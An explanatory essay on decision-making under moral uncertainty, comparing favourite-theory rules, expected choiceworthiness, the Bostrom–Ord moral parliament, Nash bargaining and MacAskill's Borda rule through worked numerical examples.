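# Voting between moral theories: the moral parliament and the Borda rule under moral uncertainty

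## Why treat uncertainty between moral theories as a vote?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims are true, rather than about the facts they apply to. A person with £20 to spend may know that it would buy four bed nets and protect eight children from malaria for two years, but not know whether she ought to buy the nets or may go out to dinner instead. Catholic theologians argued over similar questions in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and analytic philosophers took them up again from the late 1970s.

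The modern literature relies on three terms. A person's *credence* in a moral theory is how probable she thinks it is, from 0 to 1. An option's *choiceworthiness* is how strongly a given theory favours it. The *appropriate* option is the one to choose given her uncertainty between theories. Some proposals for finding the appropriate option borrow from the theory of elections and bargaining. The two main ones are the moral parliament, an imagined assembly of theories that Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 and developed with Toby Ord, and William MacAskill's use of the Borda rule, a points system for ranked ballots.

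Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that moral uncertainty affects what anyone ought to do. They hold that the true moral theory settles this, whatever the agent believes. Weatherson adds that being guided by rightness as such is a kind of fetish. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that a conscientious person can care both about rightness and about what makes acts right. They also argue that a diner who thinks eating foie gras might be wrong, and who would enjoy risotto just as much, makes some kind of mistake if she orders the foie gras.

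### Three rules and one dinner

The case for voting starts from the failures of simpler rules. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) illustrates them with a case called "Kira's Dinner". At a restaurant, Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four moral views. Three are forms of utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, but they differ over whose welfare counts. Under Human Welfare, only the welfare of humans counts. Under Vertebrate Welfare, the welfare of many other animals, including pigs, also counts, but clams count for little or nothing. Under Animal Welfare, the welfare of all animals counts. The fourth view, No Pork, flatly prohibits eating pork.

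| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Allowed | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Allowed | Wrong | Allowed |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Allowed | Allowed |

**My Favourite Theory** is the rule that you should follow the theory in which you have the highest credence. For Kira that is Human Welfare, so she orders the pork pie. The rule is easy to apply and never requires weighing one theory against another. Edward Gracely defended a version of it in 1996, as did Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman in 2014.

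The problem with this rule is that its answer depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 10 per cent in ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to pursue only their own good. If she divides her 90 per cent equally among ten of the many varieties of utilitarianism, each gets 9 per cent, egoism becomes the favourite, and the rule may require an act that she is 90 per cent sure is wrong.

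Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two theories count as versions of one theory only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this test makes matters worse. Someone might be almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but unsure how much more. Under the test, each possible weighting is a separate theory. In their example, she gives 1 per cent credence to each of 98 such versions and 2 per cent to utilitarianism, so she must follow utilitarianism even where all 98 versions agree against it. Gustafsson gave up the rule in 2022 for a further reason. As Christian Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and MacAskill describe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the rule can lead an agent through a series of choices that is worse in expectation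 than some available alternative on every theory she finds at all credible.

Under **My Favourite Option**, a person chooses the option most likely to be permissible. Kira adds up the credences along each row of the table. The pie gets 40 per cent, the linguine 50 (30 from Vertebrate Welfare and 20 from No Pork) and the curry 30, so she orders the linguine. Splitting a theory into ten variants doesn't change the result, as long as the variants agree about the meal.

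But "wrong" in that table covers very different things. On Human Welfare, the curry is wrong only because Kira would have enjoyed the pie a little more, while on Animal Welfare, the linguine is wrong because animals die for it. My Favourite Option and My Favourite Theory both treat the two alike.

A medical case from MacAskill and colleagues shows this drawback more clearly. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, who is a chimpanzee. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with a welfare of 50 and Charlotte dies. If Charlotte gets it all, she survives with a welfare of 100 and Anne dies. If Susan splits the drug, both survive with a welfare of 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Splitting the vial is a close second on both views, so it is certain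 to be slightly wrong, and neither My Favourite Theory nor My Favourite Option can select it. Yet giving the whole vial to either patient has an even chance of being gravely wrong, and splitting it looks like what a careful person would do.

**Maximising expected choiceworthiness** (MEC) selects splitting. The rule multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Giving Anne everything scores 50 on either view, for an average of 50. Giving Charlotte everything scores 0 or 100, depending on the view, which also averages 50. Splitting scores 49 or 98, for an average of 73.5.

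Weighting moral theories by their probability extends the standard treatment of uncertainty about facts to morality. MacAskill and colleagues see no good reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise, but they argue that this doesn't matter, since the same is true of mathematics. Someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7. They also describe a woman who thinks it wrong to eat any animal that is a person, and is unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what personhood requires, and it would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

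However, too much sensitivity to stakes can lead to *fanaticism*, where an improbable theory determines a decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Even if a person had very little credence in this theory, it might still determine most of what she did.

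Infinite stakes make the problem worse. Suppose that Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, on which the lie is worth +9.99, and gives 1 per cent to an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. One per cent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so under MEC Doug should let the ten people die. In practice he should also give a little credence to theories on which letting them die is infinitely wrong, or lying infinitely right, and when a sum includes infinities of both signs there is no average to maximise. MacAskill and colleagues answer that expected value breaks down in the same way over facts, for instance when someone gives a tiny probability to an infinitely good heaven. That is a fair defence of treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it doesn't resolve Doug's case. They also suggest that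 absolutism may only rank acts, without measuring how much worse one is than another, in which case it would not belong in an average.

### What an average needs

Susan's case was easy to calculate because both of her views measure the same thing, welfare, in the same unit. Kira's case comes with no numbers at all. Newberry and Ord think it plausible that MEC would favour the lentil curry, the only meal that involves neither pork nor the slaughter of creatures that might matter morally. Invented figures show what such a verdict requires. Let each entry be how far a meal falls short of the best meal on that theory:

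| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 0 | −50 | −50 | −100 | −40 |
| Linguine with clams | −1 | 0 | −20 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Lentil curry | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |

The curry wins. But if the −20 for clams were −5, the linguine's total would be −0.9, and it would beat the curry. The two meals tie at −7. The verdict therefore depends on how bad the death of some clams is on one theory compared with how bad a slightly duller dinner is on another. This is an *intertheoretic comparison*, which weighs how much is at stake on one moral theory against how much is at stake on another, and the four theories don't provide it.

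Averaging the scores that moral theories give to options requires two things that can be missing. The first is a measure, within each theory, of how much better one option is than another. A *cardinal* theory provides this, while an *ordinal* theory only ranks the options. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Kant's ethics is plausibly ordinal. On their reading, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask whether the first gap is larger than the second. One could score the three acts 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 1 and 1,000. Both sets of scores preserve the ranking, and nothing in Kant favours either, but they can lead to opposite results when averaged with another theory's scores.

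Cardinal theories get their numbers from how they rank gambles. If, under utilitarianism, saving one person for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of saving two or none, then the step in value from saving none to saving one is the same size as the step from saving one to saving two. Kant's ethics may not provide such numbers, because there may be no odds at which a gamble between failing to help and committing murder is exactly as bad as a lie.

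Even cardinal theories may lack a common unit. The gambles fix a theory's scale only up to the choice of a unit and a zero point, much as temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If a function *CW* represents a theory's choiceworthiness, so does *k* × *CW* + *c* for any positive *k* and any *c*. Each theory therefore has its own arbitrary unit, with no rate for converting one theory's unit into another's.

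The book's example is utilitarianism and prioritarianism. On both theories, saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so the obvious exchange rate seems to be that saving a life is worth the same on each.

Suppose that Annie and Betty have each lived 16 years and that a drug would give each of them nine more. If utilitarianism measures welfare in years, saving the second woman as well as the first adds 25 − 16 = 9 units of value. On a version of prioritarianism that values each life at the square root of its years, it adds √25 − √16 = 1. If we equate these gains, one prioritarian unit is worth nine utilitarian ones. If both women are 64 instead, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit is worth between 16 and 17 utilitarian ones. (The book rounds the gain to 0.5 and gets 18.) The exchange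 rate therefore depends on whose lives we use to set it. The underlying question of whether prioritarianism is utilitarianism with extra concern for the badly off or utilitarianism with less concern for the well off has no evident answer.

Philosophers have tried several ways to make different theories' scores comparable. One is to use a value the theories share. Someone who is sure that welfare matters, and unsure only whether beauty matters too, can let a unit of welfare count the same on both views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is little help in comparing utilitarianism with Kant's theory. Another approach assumes that every theory ranks its options on a single scale of choiceworthiness, but it is not obvious that rival theories use the same scale, or what could count as evidence that they do. A third creates a common scale statistically. Variance voting,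 for example, gives every cardinal theory's scores the same spread.

Many writers long considered these gaps fatal. Gracely concluded that weighing rival theories' stakes was "ultimately meaningless and fruitless", and went back to following the single most probable theory. Jacob Ross argued instead that intertheoretic comparisons must be possible, because without them there would be almost no basis for rational choice. Both assumed that an agent who cannot average across theories can do no better than follow the theory they find most probable.

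### Theories as voters

Elections are a counterexample to that assumption. A ranked ballot records which candidates a voter prefers, without asking how strongly, and the count never compares the strength of one voter's feelings with another's. Those are the two kinds of information that moral theories may fail to provide. MacAskill's proposal is to carry the machinery over:

| Collective choice | Moral uncertainty |
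|---|---|
| Voters | Moral theories |
| A voter's preferences over candidates | A theory's choiceworthiness ranking of options |
| A voter's weight in the count | The agent's credence in the theory |
| Voting rule | Rule for finding the appropriate option |
| Adding up everyone's utility | Maximising expected choiceworthiness |

The last row matters because MacAskill would replace maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) with voting only in some cases. Since Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), economists have sorted methods of collective choice by the information they use: whether utilities measure more than the order of a person's preferences, and whether they can be compared between people. When both hold, many favour a weighted sum of utilities. When neither does, the available methods are roughly those of voting theory. MacAskill and colleagues divide moral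 uncertainty in the same way, using MEC where the theories are cardinal and comparable, and a vote where the theories only rank options.

Voting also limits fanaticism, because a theory's weight in the count depends on its credence and not on how high the stakes are according to the theory. If Doug's absolutism is treated as a voter with a ranked ballot, it has 1 per cent of the weight, and that weight is not multiplied by infinity. However, ranked ballots have some of the insensitivity to stakes that counted against My Favourite Option. The ballot from Human Welfare is the same whether Kira would barely notice the difference between the meals or would be miserable over the curry. When a theory really is ordinal, a ranked ballot loses no information, because the theory only ranks the options.

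The analogy is loose in several places. Citizens usually have one vote each, but theories are weighted by credence, so a shareholders' meeting is a better comparison. The reason for sharing influence is also different. Citizens get equal votes out of fairness, but, as Andrew Sepielli has objected, nobody can be unfair to a theory. MacAskill and colleagues accept this and argue from neutrality instead. If there is no fact about which of two theories has more at stake, any exchange rate that lets one of them dominate is a bias in the method.

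A more awkward difference is that moral theories in the same problem can supply different kinds of information, whereas economists generally assume that all the individuals in a problem supply the same kind. A real agent may have credence in two forms of utilitarianism that share a unit, a prioritarian view that does not share it, and a Kantian view with no units at all. Counting only rankings would discard the extra information in the first three theories, and averaging would leave out the Kantian view, so a complete account needs some way of combining theories that supply different kinds of information.

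The remaining difference is that real voters can misreport their preferences to get a better result, which designers of electoral systems work hard to discourage. A moral theory can't do this, because the agent already knows how it ranks her options, so a rule's weakness against tactical voting is no reason to reject it. This holds for MacAskill's approach, which borrows only the counting of votes, but Bostrom and Ord's parliament also gives each theory delegates who trade votes and make deals before any count takes place.

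## How does a moral parliament reach a decision?

Bostrom described the moral parliament in a short 2009 blog post, reprinted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 thread on the forum LessWrong. Each theory sends delegates to the parliament in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote. The agent should do whatever the parliament decides.

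Under ordinary majority rule, delegates of a theory with 51 of the 100 seats would win every vote and never need to bargain. Bostrom therefore proposed that the delegates believe the vote is a lottery, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. This false belief gives a majority some reason to make concessions. The parliament actually always takes the option with the most votes, so the agent never has to act on an unpopular option that happened to win a draw.

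In Bostrom's example, an agent has 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of welfare. The egoist delegates mostly get their way, but the utilitarian delegates can give up influence on issues they consider less important in exchange for concessions on those they think matter far more. The agent might end up giving part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise living completely selfishly.

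### Proportional chances voting

Newberry and Ord turned this sketch into a procedure in 2021. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. As in Bostrom's version, delegates believe that a lottery will decide the result, but the most popular option wins. Newberry and Ord call the lottery *proportional chances voting*.

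The lottery encourages delegates to compromise because every vote appears to shift the odds. Suppose 90 delegates favour one option and 10 favour another, which the 90 consider terrible. The 90 believe the terrible option has a 10 per cent chance of winning, so they would make concessions to remove that chance.

Newberry and Ord apply the procedure to Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her parliament has 40 delegates for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. Everyone except the Human Welfare delegates strongly opposes the pie, only the Animal Welfare delegates strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, though they admit the case has too little detail for a formal verdict.

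The delegates seem unlikely to settle on the curry by bargaining over dinner alone. Curry is the worst of the three meals according to Human Welfare, so that theory's 40 delegates cannot gain from a deal that makes curry certain. The Vertebrate Welfare delegates prefer the linguine, and the Animal Welfare delegates have nothing to offer them for switching to curry. Without a deal, the result depends on the No Pork delegates, who don't mind which of the other two meals Kira eats. If they vote for the linguine, it wins with 50 votes. If they vote for the curry, the pie wins with 40 votes to 30 for each of the other meals, although 60 delegates strongly oppose it. The No Pork delegates have no reason to prevent this, because they believe in the lottery, and moving votes between the linguine and the curry leaves the pie's apparent chance at 40 per cent. Choosing the curry would probably require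 a trade across several decisions, in which the Human Welfare delegates accept the curry in return for votes on something they care about more.

When there are only two options and the delegates have nothing else to trade, the procedure reduces to majority rule. A contributor to the LessWrong thread described a case in which option A is slightly better than option B on one theory, but vastly worse on another theory that is slightly less probable. Each delegate votes for the option their theory favors, so A wins. To give the delegates something to trade, other contributors suggested letting them bargain before they know which decisions they will face, or having the agent add dummy motions.

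### Can a parliament find compromises that MEC misses?

Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament handles compromise better than MEC does. In their example, each of two options is excellent on one theory and barely acceptable on the other. A third option that is reasonably good on both seems better than either. They plot the options on a graph, with one theory's scores on each axis, and draw a straight line between the two extreme options. MEC can never select a compromise below the line, whatever the credences and exchange rate, and it selects one just above the line only for a narrow range of them. They think a parliament can find both kinds of compromise.

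Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a set of scores that makes the claim easy to test, although neither paper runs the test:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the two theories have equal credence and their delegates make no deal, half the delegates vote for A and half for B. Each side expects 0.5 from that lottery, so both do better by agreeing on C.

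Now suppose that C scores only 0.4 on each theory, which puts it below the line. Each theory's delegates would prefer C to the lottery only if they had less than 40 per cent of the seats. The two shares add up to 100 per cent, so no split of credence makes both sides prefer C. This holds for any option below the line, because the two sides' expectations from the lottery always add up to 1 and the option's scores add up to less. The delegates' dislike of risk doesn't change this, since the scores already reflect how each theory ranks gambles. The voting rule that Newberry and Ord recommend therefore misses the same compromises as MEC.

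Their claim is more plausible above the line. Suppose C is worth 0.7 again and credence in Theory 1 is 80 per cent. If the two scales are comparable, MEC gives A 0.8 and C 0.7, so it selects A. In the parliament, Theory 1's delegates would refuse to make C certain, because they expect 0.8 from the lottery. But the two sides could make a partial deal, in which Theory 2's 20 delegates switch from B to C and some of Theory 1's 80 delegates switch from A to C. Both sides gain if between 9 and 46 of the 80 switch. A still has the most votes if fewer than 30 switch, and C wins if more than 30 do. The procedure doesn't determine which of these deals the delegates reach.

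The delegates also have to keep their promises. At equal credence, suppose that both sides agree to vote for C, but Theory 2's delegates vote for B. The resulting lottery is worth 0.85 to them and 0.35 to the other side, whereas keeping the deal would have given each side 0.7. Each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but if both cheat, each is back at 0.5. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) describes the same problem among human voters, who ignore good compromises under a plain proportional lottery if they vote strategically.

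Their remedy is a ballot that makes support conditional. A voter who rates an option at 13 out of 100 counts as approving it only if fewer than 13 per cent of all voters don't approve it. The procedure then draws one ballot at random and, from the options that voter approves, picks the one with the most approval overall. A compromise that everyone rates above zero is certain to win. In more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, voters' average satisfaction was about 61 per cent under this method, 57 per cent when a random ballot alone decided the outcome, and about 67 per cent under four common majority methods. Someone imagining a moral parliament can stipulate that the delegates are honest, but that stipulation is one more rule the procedure needs.

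### Bargaining by formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the vote and use a formula from bargaining theory, the *asymmetric Nash bargaining solution*. It requires a *disagreement point*, which gives the score on each theory if the talks fail. For every option, and every lottery over options, one takes each theory's gain over the disagreement point, raises it to the power of the credence in that theory, and multiplies the results. With two theories, the quantity to maximise is

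(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂

where *u* is the score on a theory, *d* the score at the disagreement point and *p* the credence.

With 80 per cent credence in Theory 1 and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the product for A in the table above is 0, because A is no better than disagreement on Theory 2. The product for C is 0.7. A lottery that gives C with probability *q*, and otherwise A, scores 1 − 0.3*q* on Theory 1 and 0.7*q* on Theory 2. Its product, (1 − 0.3*q*)^0.8 × (0.7*q*)^0.2, is highest when *q* is two thirds, at about 0.72. The solution is therefore a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of C, whereas MEC on the same scale selects A.

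The formula doesn't require comparing one theory's units with another's. Doubling all of a theory's scores multiplies every product by the same amount, so the order of the products stays the same. Splitting a theory with a credence of 0.8 into identical copies with credences of 0.5 and 0.3 also makes no difference, because *x*^0.5 × *x*^0.3 = *x*^0.8. But the formula cannot include ordinal theories, because it needs cardinal scores.

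The disagreement point is hard to choose. When a union and an employer fail to agree, there may be a strike, and both sides can estimate their losses from it. Moral theories are not really negotiating, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates: each theory's worst available score, a lottery in which each theory's favourite option wins with a probability equal to the credence in that theory, and something from outside the bargaining problem, such as doing nothing.

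The choice of disagreement point can change the answer substantially. In the example, the lottery between favourites scores 0.8 on Theory 1 and 0.2 on Theory 2. Using those scores as the disagreement point raises A's chance from 33 per cent to about 64 per cent. It also means that credence counts twice, first in the lottery and then in the formula's powers. Contributors to the LessWrong thread disagreed about whether it should count twice.

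Some disagreement points even bring back fanaticism. Suppose that only A and B are available and that credence in Theory 2 is 1 per cent. Suppose also that disagreement is exactly as bad as A on Theory 2 but catastrophic on Theory 1, where the gap between B and disagreement is more than 99 times the gap between A and B. The formula then selects B, the option that the improbable theory favours. In bargaining terms, Theory 1's delegates have so much to lose from a breakdown that they accept B.

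Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of MEC is better. They mainly have in mind versions that set the exchange rate statistically, as variance voting does. One of their reasons concerns James, who is unsure whether to give to a charity that fights poverty or one that helps animals. If disagreement gets the worst score on each theory and each charity's value rises in proportion to its funding, the Nash solution lets James split his budget in proportion to his credences, which appeals to many donors. But tossing a coin weighted by his credences and giving all the money to the winner satisfies the formula equally well, because the expected scores are the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the coin. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, have since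 developed another bargaining approach specifically to support proportional splitting.

Their other reason is that the formula can give different results depending on whether the agent considers her decisions separately or together. They think the most plausible reason to resist their conclusion is a wish to avoid fanaticism. The journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which approach is better.

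### One decision at a time, or all at once

Newberry and Ord's parliament also gives different results depending on how the agent divides up her decisions. Suppose that three theories each have a third of the seats. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the options come up two at a time and the delegates have nothing to trade, the parliament chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

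Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, but they regard it as almost necessary to avoid fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that every approach to factual uncertainty is either reckless in pursuing tiny chances of enormous gains, too timid about them, or liable to cycles of this kind.

Considering decisions separately can also produce results that are poor according to every theory. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

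| | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund homeless support | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund homeless support | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny takes the choices one at a time, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the average score is 0 on both theories. If she takes the choices together, the Nash solution is to let two die and fund the extinction work, which scores 9 on both theories. MEC gives the same answer either way, as long as the theories treat the two issues as separable.

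The remedy seems to be bringing more decisions before the parliament at once. Newberry and Ord accept that only a single decision covering the agent's whole life would remove the problem entirely, and that nobody could work out what a parliament would decide in that case. They suggest convening it for decisions with significant moral stakes and reasonably clear options. This advice is practical, but an agent who follows it can still make a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another series she could have made.

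### Gustafsson's objection

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, constructs a case in which this happens because the agent's credences change. She thinks that two theories are equally likely. A new argument is about to appear, and she knows that it will raise her credence in one of them, say to 60 per cent, but not which one. She will then face a choice between "up" and "down", with scores that depend on the news:

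| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| News favours Theory 1: up | 5 | 1 |
| News favours Theory 1: down | 4 | 4 |
| News favours Theory 2: up | 1 | 5 |
| News favours Theory 2: down | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, she goes up in either case, because up is better on whichever theory the news has favoured. But if Theory 1 is true, there is only a 60 per cent chance that the news will favour it, so always going up has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down scores 4. The figures for Theory 2 are the same. She can therefore be certain before the news arrives that always going up is the worse plan, whichever theory is true. Each calculation uses only one theory's scores, so the argument doesn't require comparing units between theories. More generally, if the news shifts her credence by ε, always going up has an expected score of 3 + 4ε, which is less than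 4 whenever ε is below a quarter.

The objection applies to other rules that avoid intertheoretic comparisons. With two options, the Borda rule gives +1 to the better option on each theory and −1 to the worse, so up gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and down gets −0.2. Variance voting equalizes the stakes, so the three-point difference on one theory counts for no more than the one-point difference on the other, and up, the better option on the more probable theory, wins again. One could instead calculate the scores over all possible options, but Gustafsson points out that there seem to be infinitely many, which would leave most Borda scores undefined. MacAskill and colleagues avoid the infinities in variance voting by weighting possible options by probability. Gustafsson replies that if the weights come from the agent's original credences, what she should do now would depend on her past beliefs.

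He does not discuss the parliament, but with two options and nothing to trade, the parliament reduces to majority rule, so an agent who follows it also goes up. The Nash solution fails too if the agent applies it to each choice separately. If the disagreement point is the worst score on each theory, the agent goes up with 60 per cent probability, which gives an expected score of 3.64 on both theories.

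One reply is that the agent should settle on a plan before the news arrives. Theory 1's delegates would then want to go up only if the news favours Theory 1, a plan that scores 4.6 on their theory and 2.8 on the other. Theory 2's delegates would want the reverse. A lottery between the two plans is worth 3.7 to each side, so a parliament that met in advance could agree on always going down, which is worth 4 to each. Gustafsson objects to such plans because they require the agent to ignore new moral evidence, and because it is hard to see why the time when she made the plan should have special authority later. Once the news arrives, one theory's delegates will have 60 of the 100 seats and will do better by breaking the agreement.

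MEC avoids the problem as long as the agent keeps the same exchange rate between the theories, even if that rate is arbitrary. Gustafsson thinks any such rate is probably arbitrary, but concludes that MEC might still be the best approach. This weakens the main argument for a parliament, which is that it doesn't need exchange rates.

### No agreed constitution

MEC borrows from the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, but Newberry and Ord acknowledge that political theory offers no equally settled model for a moral parliament. Real parliaments differ from one another in almost every respect, and impossibility theorems show that every voting method has at least one important defect. Specifying the best moral parliament may be about as hard as designing the ideal government. Newberry and Ord regard this as a challenge but not a decisive objection.

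Some rules make the parliament equivalent to rival approaches. If the largest party has absolute power, it is equivalent to My Favourite Theory. If delegates approve or reject each option and cannot make deals, it is equivalent to My Favourite Option. If they honestly score every option on a common scale and the highest total wins, it is equivalent to Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness (MEC). This makes the parliament a useful framework for comparing approaches, but advice to follow a moral parliament has little content until someone specifies the rules.

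Bostrom acknowledged two of the gaps in a comment quoted in the LessWrong thread. He wanted to rule out blackmail between delegates but had not fully specified it, and he had not said who sets the agenda. Under the supposed lottery, a single delegate out of a hundred can threaten to vote for an option that the others consider catastrophic, and demand concessions for not doing so. A ban on threats would have to distinguish this delegate from one who sincerely favours the catastrophic option and can demand the same concessions. The agenda matters because the order of votes can change the outcome. In the three-theory cycle, C wins if A faces B first and the winner faces C, but A wins if B faces C first and the winner faces A.

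## Why does MacAskill choose the Borda rule, and does it survive the objections?

MacAskill proposed the Borda rule in his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), for an agent who has credence only in ordinal theories. He developed the proposal in a 2016 article, which is the source of most of the chapter on ordinal theories in *Moral Uncertainty*.

When every theory is ordinal, nobody can object that My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option ignore the size of the stakes, because ordinal theories only rank options. MacAskill therefore needs a different reason to reject them, and he finds one in a case called "Judge". Julia is trying Smith for murder and is very confident that he is innocent. If she acquits him, the crowd outside will riot and kill several people. If she calls for a retrial, he will go free later, when a riot is much less likely. If she convicts him, the crowd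 will go home.

| | Utilitarianism (35%) | Common-sense morality (34%) | Deontological theory (31%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: convict | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |
| B: retrial | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| C: acquit | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Both favourite-based rules select conviction, although Julia is 65 per cent confident that it is the worst option. She is certain that a retrial is at least second best, but neither rule counts second-place rankings.

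Under the Borda rule, an option's *Borda score* on a theory is the number of available options that it outranks minus the number that outrank it. Its *credence-weighted Borda score* is the sum of its scores on all the theories, each multiplied by the credence in that theory. The appropriate option is the one with the highest total. With credences in percentage points, the retrial scores 35 × 0 + 34 × 2 + 31 × 0 = 68, acquittal scores −8 and conviction −60. When no theory ranks two options equally, counting only the options below each one produces the same order. On that count the retrial gets 35 × 1 + 34 × 2 + 31 × 1 = 134, acquittal 96 and conviction 70.

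### The case against Condorcet methods

Julia could also have chosen the retrial by comparing the options in pairs. She is 65 per cent confident that a retrial is better than conviction and 69 per cent confident that it is better than acquittal. An option that beats every other option in this way is a *Condorcet winner*, and a voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists is a Condorcet method. MacAskill and colleagues call these methods the gold standard in voting theory.

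The Borda rule uses the same pairwise votes but adds up the margins. The retrial's score of 68 is its 30-point win over conviction plus its 38-point win over acquittal. MacAskill and colleagues compare Condorcet methods and the Borda rule to two ways of judging a tennis tournament. In their example, one player beats everybody, but always in a final-set tiebreak. Another loses to her by two points but beats everyone else in straight sets. A Condorcet method picks the first player and Borda picks the second. MacAskill and colleagues don't think it's obvious which approach is right for moral theories.

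Some cases have no Condorcet winner. In "Hiring Decision", Jason must choose between three applicants. A is a single mother with no other options for work, B is a recent graduate from a privileged background with the best qualifications, and C is a young black man from a poor background who has other options. Jason gives 30 per cent credence to a virtue theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30 per cent to a non-consequentialist theory that ranks them B, C, A, and 40 per cent to a consequentialist theory that ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30.

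The three rankings are rotations of one another, so MacAskill thinks that the one with the most credence should decide the outcome, and C should win. The Borda rule also picks C. Each applicant gets one point for every applicant ranked below them, weighted by credence, which gives C 110 points, A 100 and B 90. The Simpson–Kramer method, a simple Condorcet method that picks the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest, picks C too, because C's only defeat is by 20 percentage points, while A and B each lose once by 40.

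The two rules differ in how they respond to changes in credence. MacAskill requires that if credence in one theory rises and credence in the others falls in proportion, the result must not get worse according to the first theory. He calls this *Updating Consistency*, and in the interview *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty* he named it as his key reason for preferring Borda.

His counterexample to the Simpson–Kramer method is "Tactical Decisions". Jane, a military commander, must take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital to distract the enemy, killing ten civilians (A), bomb an ammunition factory, killing ten engineers (B), go in moderately armed (C), or arm her soldiers so heavily that no enemy soldier survives (D). She then hears new arguments for the last of her five theories:

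| Theory | Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| Partialist consequentialism | D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Mild non-consequentialism | D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

The worst defeats change as follows:

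| Option | Worst defeat before | Worst defeat after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6/16, to D | 10/20, to D |
| B | 6/16, to A | 2/20, to A and to D |
| C | 8/16, to B | 4/20, to B |
| D | 4/16, to C | 8/20, to C |

The winner changes from D to B, even though thoroughgoing non-consequentialism, the only theory to gain credence, ranks D above B. This happens because the theory also ranks C above D, so the extra credence makes D's loss to C larger, and the Simpson–Kramer method scores each option only by its largest loss.

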